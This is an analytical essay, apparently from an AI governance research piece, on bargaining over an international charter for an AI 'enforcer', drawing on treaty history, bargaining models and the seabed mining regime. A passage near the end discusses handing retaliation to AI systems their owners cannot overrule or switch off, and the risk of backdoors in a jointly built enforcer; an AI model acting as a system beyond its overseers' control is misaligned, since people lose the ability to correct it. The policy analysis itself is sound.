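In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States its "maximum bargaining power". Fearon reads the memo as the reasoning of a state that holds out because it expects its rival to give in first, whereas the political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Even on Fearon's reading, Dulles wanted to wait because he expected the Soviet Union to weaken. The memo is evidence that a government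 may hold out for better terms, but not that it does so because it cares about the distant future.

A deadline can help end a stalemate in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let several such deadlines pass. A deadline helps only if the parties believe it will hold. Rapid AI progress could create a credible deadline if each founder thought its rival might soon win a decisive lead, but a founder that expected to win would have less reason to hurry.

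### Attempts to measure the effect

Fearon did not test whether patience itself causes delay, because he saw no good way to measure how much governments care about the future. Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, looked for indirect measures of the shadow of the future to study how it affects states' decisions to bargain. They assumed that this shadow is longer for two states that belong to many of the same international organisations, have fast-growing economies and do not face an election soon.

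A weakness of these measures is that states that share many organisations may bargain differently because they trade more or know each other better. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, welcomes the measures but doubts that they isolate the shadow of the future, so he varies the time horizon in a laboratory.

Tingley recruited 72 students and paired them anonymously to divide a resource. In each period, player A offered player B a share. If B accepted, they divided the resource and might play another period. If B refused, each lost a fifth of one period's resource, and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for as long as the game lasted. A had a 30% chance of winning this lottery in the first period but 70% in every later one. B therefore knew its position would get worse and that A could not promise to remain generous.

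Half the students played a game with a 30% chance of another period, so it lasted 1.4 periods on average. For the other half, the chance was 70% and the average was 3.3 periods. In theory, B should accept a good first offer in the short game but refuse any first offer in the long one, because A then has more time to exploit its later strength.

| First offers in the second half of the experiment | Short horizon: refused | Long horizon: refused |
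|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70% of the resource | 35% | 61% |

The difference for generous offers was statistically significant, but the difference for all offers narrowly missed significance. The effect was also weaker at first. Over the whole experiment, students refused 53% of all first offers in the short game and 58% in the long one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Tingley thinks the students learned as they played. But even experienced players in the short game refused many offers that were, in theory, about good enough to accept, so fear of the future cannot have been their only reason.

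The experiment tests a different model, which Fearon published in 1995 to explain why a declining state might start a war. B refuses because it wants to avoid being exploited later, not because it wants better terms. The players also have no veil of uncertainty, since both know exactly who will become stronger. A leading AI state that was sure of being overtaken might behave like B and use its strength before losing it. A state that thought it equally likely to rise or fall would have less reason to do so.

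### When a long horizon helps

Each theory could be right about different clauses. In Fearon's bargaining model, a deal that favours a state today favours it for ever. Suppose instead that a clause gives one founder an advantage worth 1 a year until some upheaval, such as a breakthrough in AI. After the upheaval, the clause is as likely to hurt the founder as to help it, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. If the discount rate is *r* and upheavals arrive at a rate of *h* a year, the clause is worth 1/(*r* + *h*) to the founder.

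| Rate of upheaval per year | Value of the clause at a 10% discount rate | Value at a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 5 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Without upheavals, a patient founder has five times as much at stake as an impatient one, but when upheavals are frequent, patience makes almost no difference. A permanent veto in a state's own name belongs in the top row because the state keeps it through any upheaval, while a seat for whichever states are most advanced belongs lower down.

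However, a longer horizon never makes the clause worth less in this calculation. Uncertainty limits how much harder the founders bargain, but it does not make a founder prefer a fair rule. A founder will prefer one only if it expects to lose more from a biased rule after falling behind than it gains from that rule while ahead.

The voting rules in the earlier example meet this condition. A leading state gains 3 a year from a four-vote rule instead of a three-vote rule while it leads, but loses 6 a year if it falls behind. If it is equally likely to lead or fall behind, the three-vote rule is better for it by an average of 1.5 a year. A state that expects to lead for some years, and then to have an even chance of falling behind, must weigh a gain of 3 a year from the four-vote rule at first against an expected loss of 1.5 a year later. It will choose the three-vote rule only if more than two-thirds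 of the charter's value to it lies in the later period.

The higher the discount rate, the sooner the uncertain period has to begin. At 2% a year, the state will choose the three-vote rule if its secure lead lasts less than about twenty years. At 5%, the limit is about eight years, and at 20% it is just over two.

### Founders who look only a few years ahead

Vermeule's main objection to relying on lasting rules is that a founder that discounts the future heavily can rationally choose whatever suits it in the short term, even if it knows the rule will probably hurt it later. More uncertainty about the distant future may not help, because a founder that knows roughly what a rule will do in the next five years, but has no idea what it will do after that, may reasonably ignore everything after the fifth year.

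People can be quite patient about choices that span decades. *Discounting the Distant Future* reports an experiment that used government savings bonds to measure how people value money over twenty years. The average discount rate was 4.9% a year, much lower than in experiments covering days or months, and it appeared to fall further over longer periods.

Governments may be less patient than this, because their leaders can lose office. Suppose a leader discounts the future by 5% a year, has a one-in-eight chance of losing office each year, and does not care what happens after that. The leader's overall discount rate is then 20% a year. The next table shows how much of the value of a constant, permanent benefit remains if it starts late.

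| Delay before the benefit starts | 2% discount rate | 5% discount rate | 20% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 96% | 91% | 69% |
| 5 years | 91% | 78% | 40% |
| 10 years | 82% | 61% | 16% |
| 20 years | 67% | 38% | 2.6% |

The same figures show how much of a permanent rule's value comes after each date if the rule starts immediately. For a leader with a 20% annual discount rate, the first twenty years account for more than 97% of that value, so a charter could last for centuries without making the leader any more impartial.

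Vermeule's remedy is to delay the rule so that it applies only in years the founders cannot predict. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the American Constitution, for example, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. A member who may lose that election cannot be sure whether she or a rival will receive a pay rise.

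If the leading state in the example could not use either voting rule until its secure lead was over, it would compare only the later values, which are 5.5 under the three-vote rule and 4 under the four-vote rule. It would prefer the three-vote rule at any discount rate, but a higher rate would make it care less about the choice. At 20%, a twenty-year delay would leave so little at stake that the state might not bother to negotiate.

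Delay also creates little uncertainty for a founder whose position is secure. A member of Congress who always wins by a large margin knows she will probably still be in office to receive a delayed pay rise. Likewise, a state that expects to lead for fifty years knows which voting rule will suit it in twenty years.

The delay before the enforcer opens should run from the day the founders sign. If the opening date is fixed instead, the founders lose nothing by holding out until that date is near, and by then they will know much more about who will lead. Vermeule notes a similar problem with the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Congress passed its ban in 1807, when everyone knew whom it would affect. If the delay runs from signing, the founders cannot wait for their uncertainty to disappear without postponing the opening by as long as they wait.

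### Delaying the enforcer or only its seats

Rapid AI progress could make a short delay enough to leave the founders uncertain about their future positions. If the chance of an upheaval that reorders the founders is 10% a year, the chance that none has happened after twenty years is about 12%. If it is 40% a year, that chance is about 13% after only four years. The founders would be almost as uncertain with the shorter delay, but the charter would keep far more of its value: 82% instead of 38% at a discount rate of 5%, and 48% instead of under 3% at 20%.

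But companies change rank faster than countries do, so a four-year delay might leave the companies quite uncertain of their future position and do little to change the American government's mind about voting rules.

During the delay, the world would have no enforcer. If the disaster it is meant to prevent has a 5% chance of happening each year, the total risk is 19% over four years and 64% over twenty. Faster progress would shorten the necessary delay but probably raise the yearly risk. Members could also use the delay to build the systems that the charter would forbid.

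The founders could instead put the prohibitions and inspections into effect immediately and delay only the permanent seats and voting weights. The enforcer would start under interim rules that suited the strongest founders. Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, give some reason to expect this to be easier than delaying the whole enforcer. In their experiment, people cooperated much less when only the benefits of cooperation came later, and much more when only the costs did. Delaying only the seats would let the enforcer's protection begin immediately and postpone when leading states have to give up their privileges.

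Suppose the charter gives the two leading states vetoes for ten years and then switches to the three-vote rule. In the earlier example, a veto was worth 7 a year to a leading state while it led and 5 if it fell behind. If the state is equally likely to be ahead or behind after ten years, a permanent veto would then be worth 6 a year to it on average, and the three-vote rule 5.5. It therefore loses only 0.5 a year from the switch, starting in ten years. Each group of other states that stays where it is gains 8 a year, going from 1 to 9.

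| Discount rate | Cost of the switch to each leading state | Gain to each group of other states | Total value of the charter to that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The figures are yearly averages after discounting. Impatience undermines the case for lasting rules, but it makes this concession easier to obtain, because a leading state that hardly cares about the 2040s will give up its privileges in that decade for very little in return. But impatient weaker states also gain less from the concession. At a discount rate of 20%, the charter is barely better for them than no enforcer, which is worth 2, and worse than a four-vote rule from the start, which is worth 3. The bargain works best if the weaker states are more patient than the leaders.

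The switch would also have to be automatic. A leading state still ahead in the tenth year would lose 5 a year from the switch, so it would use any power it had to postpone it. The United Nations Charter required only that, if no conference to review the Charter had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the Assembly put the idea on that session's agenda. The Assembly did so in 1955, but no such conference has ever met, and the permanent members still have their vetoes.

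### Short charters and the race before renewal

The founders could instead give the charter a short term. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, argues that states limit an agreement's length when they are unsure how it will divide the benefits. No state then has to live with an unexpectedly bad bargain for long, and all of them can renegotiate once they know more. Brennan and Buchanan start from the same uncertainty but conclude that rules should last longer.

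A short charter term makes the first bargain less important. At a 5% discount rate, an advantage of 1 a year has a present value of 20 if permanent and 7.7 if it ends after ten years. Founders who expect to renegotiate should therefore hold out less over the first charter, as long as its winners do not also gain an advantage in the next negotiation. Forethought suggests expiry dates to make resource-sharing deals between great powers more modest.

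But if seats in the second charter depended on AI capability, each member would have a reason to increase its capability in the last years of the first, which is the race the enforcer is supposed to prevent. In Tullock's standard model of rent-seeking, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of a prize's value trying to win it. They would each spend 5 on the permanent advantage, or about 1.9 on the ten-year one. If they had to compete again every ten years, however, each would spend a total worth 5 today, so short terms would spread the waste out without reducing it.

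Renewal can also help weaker members, as it did under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the nuclear powers needed the support of states without nuclear weapons, as the great powers had needed the smaller states' consent in 1945. The non-nuclear states used this leverage to obtain a commitment to finish negotiating a complete test ban by 1996. But they gave up the leverage when they agreed to make the treaty permanent.

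The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allows renegotiation without requiring it. Seven of its twelve original members claimed territory in Antarctica, and the treaty neither recognised nor rejected their claims. Any member with a vote has been able to call a conference to review the treaty since 1991, thirty years after it came into force, but none has. In 1991 the members instead agreed on a protocol that bans mining and also allows a review conference after fifty years.

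The Antarctic Treaty continues if nobody acts, so it avoids a deadline at which everything is open to negotiation. Its task was also easier than an enforcer's would be. The members could leave ownership unsettled because they did not need to own the land to do research on it, whereas an enforcer cannot order a search without deciding who has a vote.

What happens by default when a term ends would matter as much as the term's length. If the enforcer's charter lapsed unless every leading state renewed it, each could demand new privileges in return for its consent. If the charter continued unless the members changed it, states that already held seats and vetoes could refuse to negotiate. The founders could keep the prohibitions in force permanently and let only the seats expire, with a general formula to fill them if the members could not agree.

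The founders could also make the date of the review unpredictable. Vermeule imagines a rule that chooses at random when a law takes effect, so that legislators cannot plan around the date. If an enforcer had a one-in-ten chance of reviewing its seats each year, a review would happen about once a decade, but members would not know which year was their last chance to race. They might instead try to stay strong all the time. A seat formula that ignored AI capability would remove this reason to race, but the states that lead in AI would have less reason to accept it.

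## Whether the rules would hold once the winners are known

A veil of uncertainty can influence what the founders sign, but the uncertainty ends once a state wins the AI race. The winner will then know what it loses under each clause, and may be strong enough to ignore them all. A fair charter helps only if the winner follows it, and founders who expect the winner to break it have little reason to negotiate one.

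### Promises that a rising power cannot make

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one will later gain more by breaking it and cannot guarantee now that it won't. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* works out when the problem is bad enough to start a fight. In his model, two rivals share a stream of benefits. They can agree on how to divide this year's benefits but cannot commit to a division for later years. Either can fight at any time, which destroys some of the benefits and gives the winner the rest.

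Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and both states value each year at 90% of the one before. The whole future is then worth 10 today, and a fight would destroy 2 of it. One state has a 70% chance of winning a fight now but only a 20% chance next year, so fighting now is worth 5.6 to it. Its rival can offer it all of this year's benefits, worth 1. But next year the rival could get 6.4 by fighting and will not accept less, which leaves the declining state at most 3.6, worth 3.24 today. The rival's best believable offer is therefore worth 4.24, so the declining state fights, even though a binding deal could have given both sides more. A deal would still have been possible if the declining state's chance of winning had fallen no lower than about 39%.

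Powell finds that, in general, bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Founders who think each is equally likely to rise do not expect power to shift against them, so this condition does not hold. It can begin to hold when one of them pulls ahead. The danger may therefore come before anyone has won, when a state can see it is about to lose.

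Powell admits that the condition seems to require an implausibly large shift in power, partly because a country can spend more on its armed forces after a setback. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where a few seats can change who controls a legislature. When Democrats there expected to lose power soon, they were more likely to impose procedures that make policies hard to change. A founder that expected to fall behind might also want a rigid charter. Sudden shifts this large are harder to explain between countries, but a decisive lead in AI would be such a shift.

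A commitment problem can also stop two sides from building something that would benefit both. Suppose a leading state has a 60% chance of still leading next year, and whoever leads takes everything, worth 1 each year. A joint inspection system would reduce the state's payoff by 0.1 this year and raise next year's total to 1.5, but would cut its chance of leading to 40%. The state expects 1.6 over the two years without the system and 1.5 with it, so it refuses, even though the system would raise the combined total from 2 to 2.4. A promise of a share of next year's gains would persuade the state if it were binding, but whoever leads next year can break it.

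### Voting rules that members will obey

The same difficulty arises each time an enforcer outvotes one of its members. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rules an organisation can sustain when no outside power makes the losing side comply. In their model, a joint action works only if every member takes part. A member who defies a vote avoids the cost of an action it opposed, but cooperation then ends for good. An outvoted member will comply if

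Loss from complying ≤ average gain per decision ÷ discount rate per decision

In the earlier example of five founders, a member gained 1 from a search it supported and lost 3 from one it opposed. The best rule required four votes and was worth about 0.06 per proposal more to each member than having no enforcer. If a search works only when everyone cooperates, an outvoted member will accept it only if its discount rate is at most about 2.1% per decision. With one proposal a year, that limit is about 2.1% a year, which would require extreme patience. With one a month, a discount rate of 28% a year would be low enough. An enforcer that makes decisions more often is easier to sustain because a member that defies it loses the benefits of more decisions in the near future.

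Raising the threshold slightly does not help, because an outvoted member still loses 3. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule members will obey is either the ideal majority rule or unanimity. Unanimity needs no enforcement because nobody is ever outvoted. In the example, it is worth only half as much as the four-vote rule, but it works no matter how impatient the members are.

Cooperation is also easier when members tend to agree. If all five wanted the same thing in half of all cases and divided at random in the rest, the four-vote rule would be worth about 0.28 per proposal, and members with a discount rate of up to 9.4% per decision would obey it. Cooperation would be harder if the members formed two hostile blocs.

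It may be best to require unanimity for the more important decisions and a majority for the rest, as the European Union does. But the world would want an enforcer for decisions such as a forced search of a leading state's laboratory, which a majority would find hardest to impose.

The model assumes that members always remain uncertain about who will win future decisions. Each decision divides them differently, so a member who loses one is as likely as any other to win the next. But once the AI companies in the earlier example knew that they would always be the target, their expected loss under the four-vote rule was 0.19 per proposal. They would not obey the rule however patient they were, because they expected to lose from every future decision too.

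Maggi and Morelli do not solve the case of unequal members, but they expect strong members would be harder to keep in line because they lose less if the organisation breaks up. The best workable rule might then give vetoes only to the strong. This is awkward for founders who have agreed on equal votes behind a veil, because if one of them wins the race, equal votes may stop working and a veto may be the only way to keep the winner in the organisation.

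### Signing before or after learning who gains

Economists have studied this timing problem most closely in pollution treaties. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that countries form coalitions more easily before they learn how a problem will affect each of them, because they are more alike then. Better scientific information could therefore do harm by making coalitions harder to form.

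An example with three countries shows how. A country's payoff is its benefit per unit of pollution cut, multiplied by the total cut by all countries, minus half the square of its own cut. The benefits per unit are 1, 2 and 3, but at first nobody knows which country has which. Countries that cooperate choose the cuts that are best for their group, while each of the others chooses the cut that is best for itself. The payoffs below are calculated from the model's formulas.

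| Benefit per unit | No treaty | All three cooperate | The country stays out and the other two cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Average | 9.7 | 18 | 17 |

A country that does not know its own row expects 18 from joining and 17 from staying out, so all three join. If they negotiate after learning their rows, the first country stays out. No two countries then cooperate either, and the total payoff falls from 54 to 29.

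But if the countries sign first and learn later, the first country ends up with nothing, whereas it would have had 5.5 without a treaty. The treaty survives only because the model does not let a country withdraw after signing, so a treaty that countries join by signing early still needs something to keep them in it.

Payments to the losers might make the rules hold. Finus and Pintassilgo (2012), in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, extend the model to any number of countries and find that learning does much less harm if the winners can compensate the losers. In the example, the three countries could get 10.5, 18 and 22.5 by staying out, or 51 in all. Cooperation produces 54, so the third country could pay the first enough to stay and still come out ahead. With ten or more countries, they also find that learning with payments produces a higher total than ignorance,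 because countries that differ have more to gain from working together.

The effect of learning also depends on what the countries are uncertain about. If they will all benefit equally and are unsure only by how much, learning does not break up the coalition, and it helps members choose the right amount of effort. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* also extends Na and Shin's model to many countries, and finds that negotiating before or after learning makes little difference.

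This suggests that an enforcer's founders should try to learn quickly how dangerous advanced AI is but take longer to learn who is ahead. They may not be able to separate the two, because inspectors who measured a laboratory's most capable system would reveal both, and the enforcer could not do its job without such inspections.

*Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) considers countries that face the same unknown damage from pollution. If they are strongly averse to risk, they usually do better by waiting to learn how bad the damage is before they decide whether to join an agreement. Forethought reached the opposite conclusion because two rivals can insure each other against losing a race, which countries can't do for a disaster that strikes them all.

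All these models assume that countries are equally ignorant. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) instead assumes that each state knows its own position but not its rival's, and the result is much less hopeful. "Deep" cooperation requires changes that are hard to reverse, so it can leave a state badly exposed if the deal collapses. A less exposed partner can then threaten to walk away unless it gets better terms.

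Suppose deep cooperation is worth 2 in total and shallow cooperation 1. If deep cooperation collapses, a vulnerable state gets −3 and a robust one −0.5. The two states bargain again after making the changes and split equally whatever they save by avoiding a collapse, so the robust state ends up with 2.25 and the vulnerable one with −0.25. If everyone could see who was vulnerable, the robust state could pay the other at least 0.25 in advance, and both would benefit. But if vulnerability is private, a robust state will claim to be vulnerable to avoid paying or to get paid, so the states may have to settle for shallow cooperation.

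AI would produce this kind of secrecy. Every state would claim to have given up everything, but if the charter later failed, a state with a hidden project would be stronger than one that had closed its advanced laboratories and let the staff disperse.

### The seabed treaty

The deep-seabed mining authority is the closest historical case of a world authority founded before anyone knew who would profit. Governments negotiated it between 1973 and 1982 as part of a convention on the law of the sea. Parts of the ocean floor beyond national waters hold potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many people expected companies to start mining them within about a decade, but nobody knew which companies would succeed or whether metal prices would make mining worthwhile.

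The 1982 convention declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created an International Seabed Authority to manage them, with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Under the paired-site rule, an applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one half to keep for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant would mine the other. The applicant also had to hand over its survey data so that the Authority could compare the halves.

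The rest of the mining regime was less even-handed. Miners could be required to sell their technology to the Enterprise, members had to help finance its first mine, and the treaty limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. After fifteen years of commercial mining, a review conference could eventually change the system by a three-quarters vote, binding even members that had rejected the change.

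The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, Britain and West Germany abstained, and none of the three signed. Other industrial states signed but held back from ratifying. These countries did not know whether seabed mining would be profitable, but they knew that their companies had most of the technology and that their governments would provide much of the money.

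They also had an alternative in national law. The American Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 let the government license its own companies to mine in international waters, and several other industrial states passed similar laws. By late 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries. It was about to come into force without the states best able to pay for the Authority or to mine.

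In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules in a separate agreement. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and they removed the review conference's power to bind unwilling members. They also divided the Authority's council into groups that could block decisions. One group has four seats for large consumers or importers of the metals, and any three of its members can block a decision. The agreement guarantees one of these seats to the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention came into force. That state is the United States, though the agreement doesn't name it, and it keeps its claim to the seat even if another economy overtakes it.

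The 1994 agreement kept the paired-site rule but gave miners better access to the reserved sites. Under that rule, a company that gives up half of a large area keeps a site as valuable as the one it loses, whoever turns out to be good at mining. The clauses that the agreement dropped had burdened a group of countries that everyone could already identify.

Britain, Germany, Japan and France then joined, but the United States did not. President Clinton's administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one through its American subsidiary. Another subsidiary, sponsored by Nauru, already held an exploration contract from the Authority in an area the paired-site rule had reserved for developing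 countries. The American application covers some of the same seabed.

The United States has gone further in 2026. In June its ocean agency, NOAA, advanced another company's application to explore the Pacific seabed (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA later certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, and conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and its commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

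The United States never joined the seabed regime, so it is not breaking a promise. Its behaviour fits Gruber's account of outside options better than Powell's account of commitment. The leading states rejected the first charter and got better terms in a second, but the strongest of them still stayed out. They did this before anyone had made money from the seabed. The winner of an AI race would have far more to gain by acting alone.

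### Making a winner keep the deal

Forethought is aware that its proposed deal between the United States and China needs enforcement. If either country could win a decisive strategic advantage by cheating, sanctions and a damaged reputation would hardly matter to it afterwards. Forethought suggests several ways to enforce the deal, some of which would require advanced AI.

In the first, the two powers grow in step. Each watches the other and retaliates against small violations, so that neither gets far enough ahead to stop cooperating. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The American and Soviet arms treaties worked in a similar way. One of them limited defences against missiles, because a country that could protect itself would have less to fear if it cheated. The two AI powers might likewise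 each keep a way to disable the other's systems. But a state might be able to secretly develop the technology for a decisive lead.

A second approach is for each power to hand some decisions to AI systems that it cannot overrule. Such a system might retaliate after a violation even when this no longer served its owner's interests, which would make the threat believable. It could also punish its own side for cheating. The Soviet Union built a crude version, known as Dead Hand, to launch nuclear missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. AI systems could respond in proportion to the offence. However, the other power would have to verify that the system worked as described and that its owner could not switch it off.

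The third approach is to build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military force strong enough to deter either power and run by AI systems designed to uphold the deal. It says such a force was never feasible before because capturing it would have become "the highest-stakes game in town". Forethought says AI systems designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check, but concedes that mechanisms put in place early in an intelligence explosion would be relatively untested.

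None of these mechanisms has to be perfect. In Forethought's example, each power gets 5,000 units under the deal, and a power that wins everything gets 10,000. Suppose a power that cheats and fails is left with 1 unit. If it values resources logarithmically, keeping the deal is worth about 3.7 points, and cheating is worth 4 points multiplied by the chance of success. It will keep the deal if cheating fails more than 7.5% of the time. Forethought does not make this calculation. The next table gives the thresholds for other values and for a milder punishment.

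| How the power values resources | Failure leaves it 1 unit | Failure leaves it 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 7.5% | 30% |
| Square root | 30% | 43% |
| Every unit equally | 50% | 56% |

A cautious winner is therefore easy to deter if failure would ruin it. A winner that valued every unit equally would cheat unless it was more likely to fail than to succeed. The second column is more realistic for a state whose nuclear weapons would protect it after a failed attempt. In every case, the decision depends on the winner's own estimate of its chances, and a government that has just pulled far ahead may be overconfident.

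Automatic punishment could also ruin both powers by mistake. If the chance of this were 1% each year, the chance of at least one such mistake in fifty years would be 39%. A power with logarithmic utility and even odds in the race would still prefer the deal, because it could accept up to a 46% chance of ending with 1 unit. But one with a 70% chance of winning would accept at most a 24% chance, so it would rather race.

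### Protecting the enforcer while it is weak

Once a jointly built enforcer was strong, it could hold the winner to the charter. Until then, something else would have to protect both the charter and the enforcer, and founders who already had such protection would have less need for an enforcer.

Suppose the enforcer takes five years to build, and an attempt to break the charter has a 2% chance of failing in the first year and a 90% chance by the fifth. A cautious leader can cheat in the first year, when the chance of failure is below the 7.5% needed to deter it, even if the average over the five years would be high enough. It also has a reason to hurry, because power shifts against it as the enforcer grows, in the way Powell describes.

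The founders can escape this circle only if something else deters cheating in the early years. The two powers might still be close enough in strength for each to damage the other's data centres, or they might depend on chips from countries that would cut off a cheater. Nuclear weapons might make it too dangerous to attempt world domination. All these deterrents are strongest before either side has a large lead, so the founders have a reason to start early even if they do not care about fairness.

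They could also arrange the work so that the early stages need little protection. Shared monitoring could come first, since an inspection office would not be worth seizing in a coup. Limits that keep the two powers level could follow, with an armed force only at the end. But this order would leave the charter dependent on the two powers' restraint for longest, and it would fail if someone gained a decisive lead before the last stage. Forethought also suggests that the powers could gradually merge functions they both perform, as European states did with trade policy and later their currencies, so that each would find it harder to manage alone.

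In the last stage, whoever seized the finished enforcer could use it to take the full 10,000 units. Both powers would have people working on its software and hardware, and each would worry that the other had built in a backdoor. Joint design reduces this risk only if each side can understand everything the other contributes. If one side was far better at AI, the other might have to trust work it couldn't understand.

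Even a successful balance between two powers would not protect everyone. If the charter promised small states fair treatment and the United States and China agreed to ignore that promise, neither would retaliate against the other. Founders behind a veil might write such a clause, but the balance of power would enforce only the clauses that at least one of the two powers wanted to defend.

### Reinterpretation and capture

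The winner may not need to break the charter if it can change what the charter means. In 1945 the great powers promised to abstain from Security Council votes on settling their own disputes. That promise is still in the United Nations Charter, unamended, but the Council has rarely applied it since the 1950s. The rule covers only disputes, and members often call a conflict a "situation" instead. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the referendum it was backing in Crimea.

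Reinterpretation can also make rules work better. The same article of the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. From early on, the Council let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. An AI charter that nobody could reinterpret would soon become outdated, since a limit on computing power restricts AI less as training methods improve. Somebody therefore has to be able to update the charter, and they can also use that power to favour a friend.

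Having an AI system interpret the rules does not solve this problem. The system's mistakes would be permanent if nobody could alter it. If the founders could alter it, they would compete over who approves the changes, and most of the people qualified to judge those changes may work in the country that leads in AI. The veil would have lifted by then, so every member would know which changes would benefit it.

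Urpelainen doubts that delegating decisions to an international organisation is enough to protect states. Powerful states have found informal ways to influence the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. In the 1960s, Kenya proposed a federation with Uganda and Tanganyika whose institutions were supposed to limit Kenya's dominance. Seats in a two-chamber legislature did not reassure Uganda, which also worried that the civil service, depending on who staffed it, might come to serve the industrial area around Nairobi whatever the constitution said.
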